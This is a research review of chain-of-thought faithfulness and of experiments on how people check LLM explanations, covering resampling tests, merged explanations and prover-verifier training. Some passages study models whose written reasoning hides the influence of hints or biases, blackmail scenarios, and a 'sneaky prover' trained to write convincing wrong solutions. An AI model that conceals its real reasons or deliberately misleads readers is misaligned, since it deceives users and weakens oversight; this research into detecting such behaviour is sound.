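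An example from Lanham and colleagues shows how multiple-choice questions can hide the effect of altering a chain of thought. The question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 7.2% of the population. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, and the model correctly calculated 6% from the altered figure. Since 6% wasn't an option, the model chose 4.67%, and the test recorded a change. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%, and if the model had picked it for that reason, the test would have recorded no change even though the model had followed the altered chain.

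### Regenerating the chain from a given step

Truncation has another weakness. If a chain needs a calculation that the model always performs near the end, an answer forced before that point will usually be wrong, however useful the earlier steps were. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoid this by letting the model finish. In their method, called resampling, they cut the chain just before a sentence, generate 100 new continuations, and compare the final answers with those of 100 continuations that keep the sentence.

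Here is an invented example for the rhinoceros question. The sentence under test is "An adult black rhinoceros weighs about 1,000 kg."

| Continuations | Number | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence stays in | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Cut before it, and the model writes much the same sentence | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Cut before it, and the model writes something different | 50 | 12 | 38 |

With the sentence, 95% of the answers are "No". After the cut, 60 of the 100 answers are "No", so the sentence seems to add 35 percentage points. But in 50 of the 100 continuations, the model wrote the sentence again. Bogdan and colleagues leave these out, which lowers the share of "No" answers after the cut to 12 out of 50, or 24%, and raises the effect to 71 percentage points.

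They express the effect as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also works when there are more than two answers. If $p(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ when the model writes a different sentence, and $q(a)$ is its share when the sentence stays in, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = 0.24\log\frac{0.24}{0.95} + 0.76\log\frac{0.76}{0.05} \approx 1.74.$$

The result would be 0 if the sentence made no difference. Using all 100 continuations after the cut would give only 0.56.

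Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model working on difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Once the model has chosen a plan, it will often do the same calculations anyway. The method takes a lot of computation. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in a chain of that length takes more than 14,000 continuations.

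The model can also bring back a missing fact later in the chain. In the example, suppose 10 of the 12 "No" answers in the last row come from continuations that give the weight a few sentences later. Of the 40 continuations that never give it, only 2 end in "No", so the fact's real effect is about 90 points. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by resampling until the content stays out of the chain.

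Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a sentence into a chain, using scenarios in which models may choose to blackmail someone or expose private information. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other chains had small and unstable effects on the decision. The effects were much larger when the model generated the sentences at that point and the researchers selected them for their meaning. A model may ignore or correct text that doesn't fit its own chain, so tests that add mistakes, like those of Lanham and colleagues, could underestimate how much a chain matters.

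In another experiment, they looked at how a hint affects the answer when the chain doesn't mention it. They put the beginning of each of 40 such chains into a prompt without the hint. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently shifted many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. This partly supports both sides of the argument over omitted hints, because the written steps carried the hint's influence but a reader could not have recognized it.

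Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether the important steps can be recognized from the text. In one geometry solution, the model considers at two different steps whether it made an earlier mistake. The first step had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer. The second, which uncovered a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Model judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A critic trained for the task did reasonably well when the final answer was wrong and poorly when it was right.

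Du and colleagues also report that longer reasoning and larger models help mainly by raising the share of responses likely to succeed from the first step. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. This claim goes too far, because their measure lets the model finish its reasoning each time. A high starting value shows that the model reliably reaches the correct answer, but it may still need every calculation on the way, and only a truncation test could show that it doesn't.

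### The case against chains as explanations, and the case for them

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. They require an explanation to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include every relevant factor that affected it. Part of their argument is that a model processes information along many routes at once, while a chain describes a single sequence of steps.

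Researchers studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 found features inside the model that estimate the rough size of the sum, alongside others that do the exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught in school. In another example, a chain of thought gives a triangle's longest side as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13, without noting the correction, so something other than the written steps must have produced the 13.

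Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a less demanding standard. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their experiment, a model judges, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a patient who differs in one or two characteristics. It does this once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

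$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If predictions are 70% accurate without explanations and 80% accurate with them, the score is $0.10/0.30$, or about 33%.

Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't guess.

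Some 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But when the sexes were reversed, it swerved and killed the four men.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because an explanation can improve predictions by a third of the possible amount and still fall well short of the completeness that Barez and colleagues ask for. Mayne and colleagues' tasks are also yes/no judgements about short profiles, where naming the deciding characteristic makes answers much easier to predict. A multi-hop question has no such characteristic, and their result can't show which of several facts an aggregator used.

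Both sides also rely on outputs that vary from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a test should account for this variation, since a model can give a different answer and explanation when run again on the same prompt.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses prediction as a training signal. A simulator, which is another language model, reads a chain written with a hint in the prompt and predicts the answer the model would give without the hint. Training rewards the chain if the prediction is right. When a chain fails, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, and the successful rewrites become training examples. The training aims only to make the chains disclose the influence of hints, so the model may go on following them.

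A model could get a high score by blaming a hint every time, so Hase and Potts measure

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A model that discloses a quarter of the hints it follows, and never attributes an answer to a hint it didn't follow, would score about $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1} = 0.5$. A model that attributes every answer to a hint would score 0 because its specificity would be 0.

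Training raised this score by about 35 points. The gain was only 2 points in a broader test, where the simulator had to predict answers to related questions instead of detecting hints. The improvement from training on hints that argue for an answer also didn't carry over to hints that argue against one. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence more than influences in general. Zaman and Srivastava had similarly warned that developers might train models to mention hints without making the rest of their reasoning more faithful.

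### Two links in a combined explanation

All these experiments test a single line of reasoning. An explanation that combines several chains can misrepresent how the answer was reached in two ways. The aggregator may cite facts that it didn't take from the chains, or the facts it cites may not have determined its answer. MCR's reader agreement of about 90% doesn't measure whether either happened.

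To test whether a fact cited in the explanation came from the chains, a researcher could delete it from every chain and run the aggregator again. Suppose five chains give the rhinoceros's weight as 1,000 kg and Schwarzenegger's best lift as 320 kg, and the combined explanation cites both. The researcher would have to remove every statement of the weight, including paraphrases and any conclusion that reveals it, because the aggregator could take the weight from a single remaining copy. If the new explanations no longer give the weight, the aggregator probably took it from the chains.

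If the aggregator still gives the weight after it is deleted from the chains, the result is ambiguous. The aggregator can supply the weight without the chains, but it may have copied it from them when it was there. Changing the weight to 300 kg in every chain gives a clearer result, because the aggregator is unlikely to produce that figure by itself. As a control, the researcher should also delete facts that the explanation doesn't cite. If deleting one of them changes the answer, the explanation omitted a fact that affected the answer. Each version needs many runs, so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for an effect.

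The second link is harder to test because the aggregator can still read the chains when it writes its answer. They give it a direct route to the answer, just as a hint in the prompt does. A researcher can separate the two routes by changing the weight in the chains and in the explanation independently, then having the aggregator write only the answer. With invented numbers, the percentage of "No" answers might be:

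| | Explanation gives 1,000 kg | Explanation gives 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Chains give 1,000 kg | 96 | 90 |
| Chains give 300 kg | 12 | 5 |

Changing the explanation moves the result by 6 or 7 points, while changing the chains moves it by about 85. This aggregator would pass the first test, because its explanation gives a figure from the chains, but fail the second, because its answer hardly depends on that explanation. Another aggregator could fail the first test and pass the second by making up a fact that no chain contains and then basing its answer on it.

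No published study appears to have run either test on an aggregator. Wu and colleagues came closest when they reversed the chains' stated answers, but they didn't examine the aggregators' explanations. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) provides indirect evidence on the second link. Corrupting a series of sub-questions and answers changed models' final answers much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain did. MCR's chains consist of sub-questions and answers, but its combined explanation is ordinary prose.

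The designs differ in how likely each link is to hold. Reasoning Consensus uses a formula to select the steps it displays, so a developer can delete a step and recalculate the answer exactly. The displayed steps are still only part of the cause, because the formula also uses the number of votes for each answer. CRAFT's second link is more doubtful, because the model's prompt already contains the majority answer. An aggregator that reasons at length first, such as AggLM, may also have settled on an answer before it starts writing the solution that the reader sees.

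An explanation could pass both tests and still omit the real cause of the answer. Suppose a hint in the question pushes all five chains towards the same wrong answer, and none of them mentions the hint. An aggregator that reports the chains accurately and relies on its own explanation will leave it out too.

### When an unfaithful argument is good enough

Barez and colleagues discuss the common argument that unfaithful explanations can still be useful. A model might recognize a disease because the case resembles others in its training data, then justify the diagnosis from textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument regardless of how the model reached the diagnosis.

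The defence is strongest when the written steps establish the answer and the reader can check every one. If a right triangle has short sides of 5 and 12, anyone can confirm that $5^2 + 12^2 = 13^2$ and that the perimeter is 30. It makes no difference whether the model calculated this or remembered it, nor would it matter which chain each step of a combined explanation came from.

The defence fails when the reader has to take a premise on trust, such as a fact that MCR made up after a failed search. It can also fail when the explanation leaves out contrary evidence, as MCR's did for Ben-Yehuda's father.

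*Correct but Incomplete CoT Explanations* reports that models often used a key fact that the researchers had added to the prompt to reach the right answer, but left it out of the explanation. Many of these explanations still looked logically sound to people who inspected them. The omission matters little to a student checking homework, but it would mislead a developer who relies on the explanation to judge whether the model can solve such problems without help.

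Decisions about people are the hardest case, because no set of checkable steps proves that an employer should interview someone. Macar and colleagues had a model assess the same résumés under names that suggested different sexes and ethnic groups. They note that models' chains almost never mention such biases. A recruiter could confirm the stated reason for a rejection, such as that the candidate is overqualified, without learning that the model might have overlooked it if the candidate had a different name. Merging five chains wouldn't reveal this if none of them mentioned the name.

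## Experiments with people checking a single explanation

Someone who reads an explanation usually has to decide whether to accept the model's answer. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves such decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. For a single decision, they consider it much less important that the explanation be faithful to how the model reached the answer. Readers risk overreliance, which means accepting an answer that is wrong, and several experiments have measured how often they do this.

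### Why many explanations don't help

In Fok and Weld's main example, a model claims that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the model. If the model draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the claim but can't refute it, because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

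Their goal is complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and a model only 10%, but the model's explanations always reveal whether its answer is right. The person accepts the right answers and solves the remaining problems alone. If $a$ is the model's accuracy and $h$ the person's, their joint accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)h = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82.$$

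Even a poor model can therefore help a little if its answers are easy to check. A person who can't check them does best by ignoring this model and stays at 80%.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the model's answer. In 24 it didn't. A typical explanation in this group highlighted the words that had most influenced the model's answer, which does little to show whether the answer is right. In 21 of the 24, the person and the model together did not outperform whichever of them did better alone. In the other three they did, but also when people saw only the model's answers and confidence. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the model together outperformed either alone. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results had been published. A stronger test would first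 measure how easily readers can check each explanation, then see whether that predicts their accuracy.

They also object to the usual way of judging reliance. A person might be right 60% of the time and unable to check the answers of a model that is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the model's answer is then sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Overreliance in an experiment can therefore come from a reasonable strategy, though it still means that the explanation didn't help the person find the error.

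### ChatGPT explanations and Wikipedia passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers, and verifying each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

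The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and the other four also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or the passages together with the explanation. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which had read the same passages and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Current models make fewer mistakes, so the exact figures are out of date.

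The table shows the percentage of correct judgements, split by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict.

| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 | |
| Passages | 79 | 54 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 | |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 | 2.7 |

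Across all claims, people were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with neither. People seem to be about as accurate with explanations as with passages, in less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had neither. People with explanations accepted 87% of ChatGPT's right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, and they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Copying ChatGPT's verdict every time would have been right about 78% of the time, so people and ChatGPT together did not achieve complementary performance.

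Showing people arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but where the ordinary explanation would have been right, they rejected more true claims and accepted more false ones. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. He ranks fifth, but when the researchers asked ChatGPT to support the claim, it wrote that he ranks third. Participants most often chose the side that seemed more convincing, and the made-up ranking supported the false side.

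Si and colleagues conclude that adding the explanation to the passages had no benefit over the passages alone. The experiment was too small to establish this. Each participant saw only about four claims with a wrong explanation. When the explanation was right, people who had both were eight percentage points more accurate than people who had only the passages ($p = 0.07$). The evidence that wrong explanations mislead people is more convincing, because 35% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

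### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A reader can also have too much or too little confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. Most participants lacked expertise in the academic subjects, so they had to judge mainly by the explanation.

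With the models' ordinary explanations, participants tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the model's answer before prompting it to explain, so the extra text could make the answer sound better supported without changing it.

Steyvers and colleagues compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They distinguish a calibration gap, which concerns how well confidence matches accuracy, from a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right half the time and a reader gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, a general warning might lower every estimate to 50%. The reader would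 then be well calibrated on average but still unable to tell which answers were wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, for example when an explanation opened with doubt because the model had given its answer a low probability. This is more encouraging than Zhu and colleagues' result with model raters, where cautious wording usually added less than 0.02 to verifiability. People who estimate probabilities can report a small doubt that wouldn't change a yes/no judgement, which may explain part of the difference.

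The choice of questions probably increased the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions across different levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. A participant used to a more reliable chatbot would have started with expectations that were too high. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps readers only where that confidence gives some sign that the answer may be wrong. If the model has high confidence in a false answer, the matched wording makes the explanation more misleading.

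### Turning a chain into a graph or a program

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the reasoning easier to follow. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, they compared four ways of showing solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. One was ordinary text. The other three showed the same reasoning as highlighted steps, pseudo-code or a graph, with a summary of the problem beside it and buttons for moving through the steps.

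One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. In a graph of the solution, one branch can go from 10 tiles to 60 inches to 5 feet, and another from 20 tiles to 120 inches to 10 feet. The two branches meet at 50 square feet. If a solution converts 60 inches to 6 feet, the mistake appears at one point in the graph, and the reader can see which later results depend on it.

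The analysis covers 125 undergraduates. Each judged ten solutions in one format and named the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong. They had no time limit.

| Format | Correct judgements (%) | Faulty step identified (%) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

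Participants given any of the three interactive formats scored significantly higher than those given text on both measures of accuracy, with no significant differences among the three. However, nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a participant who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. The extra features could have raised the scores partly by making people more suspicious.

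A short calculation shows that the graph group did reject more wrong solutions. If $d$ is the share of wrong solutions that people reject and $s$ the share of right ones that they accept, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9\,d + 0.1\,s.$$

Since $s$ must be between 0 and 1, $d$ was between 71% and 82% for ordinary text and between 84% and 95% for the graph. The localization results are better evidence that the graph group understood the errors, because participants who were merely suspicious wouldn't know which of four to seven steps was wrong. But each participant saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. In ordinary use, where most solutions are correct, false alarms could matter more than missed errors.

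The abstract also presents the interactive formats as faster, but none of the differences in time between pairs of formats was statistically significant. The paper gives identical test statistics, $H(3) = 13.12$ and $p = 0.004$, for accuracy, localization and time. Three sets of measurements are very unlikely to produce the same value, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons between individual formats, which have their own statistics.

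The study provides reasonable evidence that the interactive formats helped people detect errors, and participants also preferred these formats. It doesn't show which feature helped. The summary of the problem may have mattered as much as the graph, because it put the correct starting values next to the reasoning.

### Self-contained steps

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) also used grade-school mathematics but reports a different result. Each step lists its goal, premises and partial result, so a reader can check it without remembering the rest. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier ones it depends on. If a reader reports a mistake, the model keeps the steps before it and rewrites what follows.

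The analysis includes 80 online participants, 37 who saw this format and 43 who saw an ordinary chain of thought. Each checked four solutions from Llama 3.3 70B. Two were right and two contained errors the model had made itself, so a participant who accepted all four would have scored 50%.

| Measure | Self-contained steps | Ordinary chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
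| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Correct judgements | 62% | 68% |
| Participants who recognized at least one wrong answer | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

People rated the new format significantly higher for ease of use and usefulness, but it didn't improve their judgements. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Its margin of error is about 11 points either way, so a gain of more than about five points is unlikely. Nearly two thirds of the people with self-contained steps missed both wrong answers. Among those who recognized one, feedback led to a correct answer 36% of the time, compared with 60% in the other group. That difference wasn't significant either, and it is based on very few people.

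Schröppel suggests that length may have offset the benefits. The model used about 1,090 tokens per solution in this format, compared with 345 in an ordinary chain, because each step repeats its context. The model generated the two kinds of solution separately, so their errors may not have been equally easy to find. Zhou and colleagues avoided that problem by presenting the same reasoning in every format. Schröppel also excluded people who repeatedly copied text, to stop them from using outside tools. Outside the experiment, a careful reader might well use a calculator or a second chatbot.

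### Flagging possible errors

A very long chain needs some guide to which steps deserve attention. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built ReasonDiag, which flags suspicious steps and draws how later ones depend on them. It handles two kinds of error separately:

- For a factual claim, the system searches the web and shows supporting and conflicting evidence. It also flags the claim if the search finds nothing or the sources disagree.
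- For a logical step, a language model translates the premises and conclusion into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows.

The second check is strict, because the solver can flag any small gap or unstated assumption. For example, a person might accept "she was born in 1990, so she was 30 in 2020" as a reasonable approximation, but the conclusion doesn't follow unless her birthday had already passed.

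On 13 chains with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged contained one. At these rates, a chain with ten faulty sentences would get about 26 flags, 18 of them false alarms. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from an early mistake by the detector that made later steps look wrong too. The researchers accept more false alarms because it is easier for a reader to dismiss a flag than to search the whole chain for a missed error.

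Sixteen people tried the system on two chains that contained errors. They gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging correctness. But the study had no comparison group and collected only ratings and interviews, so it doesn't show that people detected more errors or worked faster with the system. Schröppel's participants also gave high ratings to a format that didn't help them judge answers.

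In one chain about baseball statistics, the model first gave a figure marked as uncertain, then later repeated it as fact without new evidence. A participant discovered this by following the dependencies from the final answer back to the original doubt.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

All these interfaces work with whatever reasoning the model produces. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had found that rewarding only correct answers made a model more accurate at grade-school mathematics but made its solutions hard for people to evaluate in limited time. AggLM is trained with the same kind of reward, so trained aggregators may also write solutions that are hard to check.

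The method uses a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays one of two roles. As a helpful prover it should write a correct and convincing solution, and as a sneaky prover it should write a wrong but convincing one. Training repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions by provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to do better in both roles against the new verifier.

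Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1. Let $q = 1$ if the solution suits the role, meaning that it is right for a helpful prover or wrong for a sneaky one, and $q = 0$ otherwise. The prover's reward $r(v,q)$ has to satisfy

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \ \text{ if } v_1 > v_2.$$

The first condition means that a helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a right answer than for a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. The second means that, among right answers, it gets a higher reward for those the verifier finds more convincing. The sneaky prover can write wrong solutions in a confident style, which keeps the verifier from simply rewarding that style.

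Kirchner and colleagues then had people judge the solutions under time limits. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The improvement suggests that text written for a small model to check can also be easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the benefit extended to people.

The second result is less reassuring. By the paper's own standard, people should accept correct solutions and reject similar-looking wrong ones. Training on sneaky solutions made the verifiers harder to fool, but the people had no such training, so the same process also produced a model that is better at misleading readers. Whether people can easily spot the helpful prover's honest mistakes is a separate question from how well they detect deliberate deception, and it is more relevant to ordinary users.

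Training the helpful prover to write checkable solutions also left it less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, though more accurate than it was before training. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap between the two trained models a legibility tax. To avoid it, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the work between two models. The solver only has to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check. They report stable training and no loss of accuracy.

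Kim and Lee also prove that the equilibria of their game correspond to translators that are both faithful and checkable. Faithful here means that the translation matches the solver's solution, which may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. The theorem is about a verifier model, so it can't establish that people would judge the translations more accurately.

An aggregator could replace the solver, and a translator could then write the explanation. But both training methods rely on problems with known answers. These are easy to find in grade-school mathematics, while many multi-hop questions have disputed or outdated answers, as the errors in MCR's datasets showed.

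### Knowledge, effort and sources

Readers' knowledge explains some of the differences between these experiments. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into how groups agree on a solution, in which people who can't solve a problem must still know enough to recognize a correct solution when someone else presents it. Zhou and colleagues' undergraduates could do grade-school arithmetic, so a clearer layout could help them apply what they knew. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants couldn't judge the academic content, so length and tone influenced them more.

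People's own knowledge can also mislead them. When Si and colleagues' participants rejected a correct explanation, 46% of the reasons they gave were personal knowledge or guesses. One participant had toured Alcatraz and seemed to remember that a false claim about its music room was true. When participants caught a wrong explanation, the most common reason, at 41%, was that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about a burial false and then gave facts that supported the claim. A reader can notice this without knowing the subject, but a better model's wrong explanations may contain fewer such contradictions.

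How hard an answer is to check depends on what it claims. Fok and Weld show this with a version of their maze where the question is which of three exits has the shortest route. A drawn path to one exit is no longer enough, because the reader still has to find the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. MCR's explanation about Ben-Yehuda's father has the same weakness as the single path.

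Checking also has to be worth the time. In Si and colleagues' experiment, passages gained 19 points over explanations when the explanation was wrong but lost 8 when it was right. If explanations are wrong with probability $e$, passages lead to more correct judgements only when

$$0.19\,e > 0.08\,(1-e), \quad \text{that is, when } e > 0.30.$$

For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the passages would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were at least eight times as harmful as rejecting a right one, even before counting the extra minute and a half. This estimate assumes that readers would respond the same way to a better model's explanations. It suggests why people might reasonably stop checking a reliable model, and why its few remaining errors could then go unnoticed.

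Access to sources matters most for facts that the reader doesn't know. With the evidence in front of them, ReasonDiag's users could diagnose explicit factual errors immediately, while subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. When participants in Si and colleagues' study had both the passages and a wrong explanation, 64% of the reasons for their correct judgements came from the passages.

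But the source and the explanation can both be inadequate for the same claim. The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. When some of that evidence was missing, the accuracy of ChatGPT's verdicts fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people given the passages also did worse.

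## Experiments with people shown several chains or a merged one

A single explanation does not show the reader whether the model would reach the same answer again. Several chains shown side by side give some indication, but merging them can remove it. Four studies provide some evidence of how people respond to agreement and disagreement in a model's output. They used different displays and asked participants different questions, and none compared a single chain with an explanation combined from several.

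### Several answers to one question

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave each of 252 people one, two or three passages answering the question "Which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science?" The correct answer was the United Kingdom. ChatGPT wrote one passage for the United Kingdom and one for Germany, and the researchers edited them to make the same supporting points about each country's universities and institutions. The other passages were paraphrases of these two. Participants couldn't look anything up, so even careful readers had little to judge by except prior knowledge and the number of passages supporting each country.

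Everyone answered the question before and after reading the passages. The table shows how many people switched to the answer in most of their passages, among those whose first answer was different.

| Passages | Passages' answer right | Passages' answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agree | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agree | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

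When the passages agreed, nearly everyone followed them, including 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer. When one passage gave a different answer, people were more cautious, and only about 70% followed the majority, whether it was right (71%) or wrong (69%). The groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, people who couldn't check the passages could hardly have done better. One participant effectively took a majority vote, reporting confidence because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

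In Lee and colleagues' study, people who read consistent passages scored about the same on average as people who read inconsistent ones on three comprehension questions. The study's conclusion that inconsistency improved comprehension is weaker than it sounds, because the benefit appeared only in a regression that also included the share of correct passages. A consistent set is either all right or all wrong, and the regression has a separate term for all-right sets. The term for inconsistency therefore seems to compare mixed sets with all-wrong ones, whose readers never see the right answer to the first comprehension question.

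The finding that inconsistency lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability is easier to accept because it also appeared in the plain averages. Some participants also said they stopped to compare the passages once they noticed the conflict. However, the experiment used only one question, and others might give different results.

The researchers also simulated models of different accuracy by resampling their data. Two passages helped comprehension slightly at every level of accuracy from 50% to 98%. Three passages generally hurt it, although the harm faded as accuracy approached 100%. If this holds more widely, showing a reader all twelve chains behind a vote could reduce comprehension.

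Extra passages may also add less information than they appear to. In a preliminary study, the team compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses to the same or similar questions. The most common difference was that one response paraphrased the other. A reader who sees three paraphrases of the same argument may mistake them for three separate confirmations.

### A contradiction the reader can resolve

A contradiction is more useful if the text contains enough information to settle it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people each answer eight factual yes/no or either/or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) had written the explanations in advance.

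The table gives the percentage of participants who ended up with the right answer. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The averages are low because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The wrong answer to such questions tends to sound more plausible, and participants shown only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

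Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The first figure is about half the second, so a reader can notice the contradiction and resolve it.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when the explanation was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the harm done by the explanation, but most people still accepted the wrong answer. The contradictions occurred on three particular questions and weren't randomly assigned, so the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt. No explanation of a right answer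 contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't measure how often one would make people reject a right answer.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) concludes that people are largely sensitive to the consistency of a model's responses and less so to their correctness. This suggests a risk in merging chains. If an aggregator removes a contradiction without correcting the answer, people could accept the explanation 83% of the time instead of 70%.

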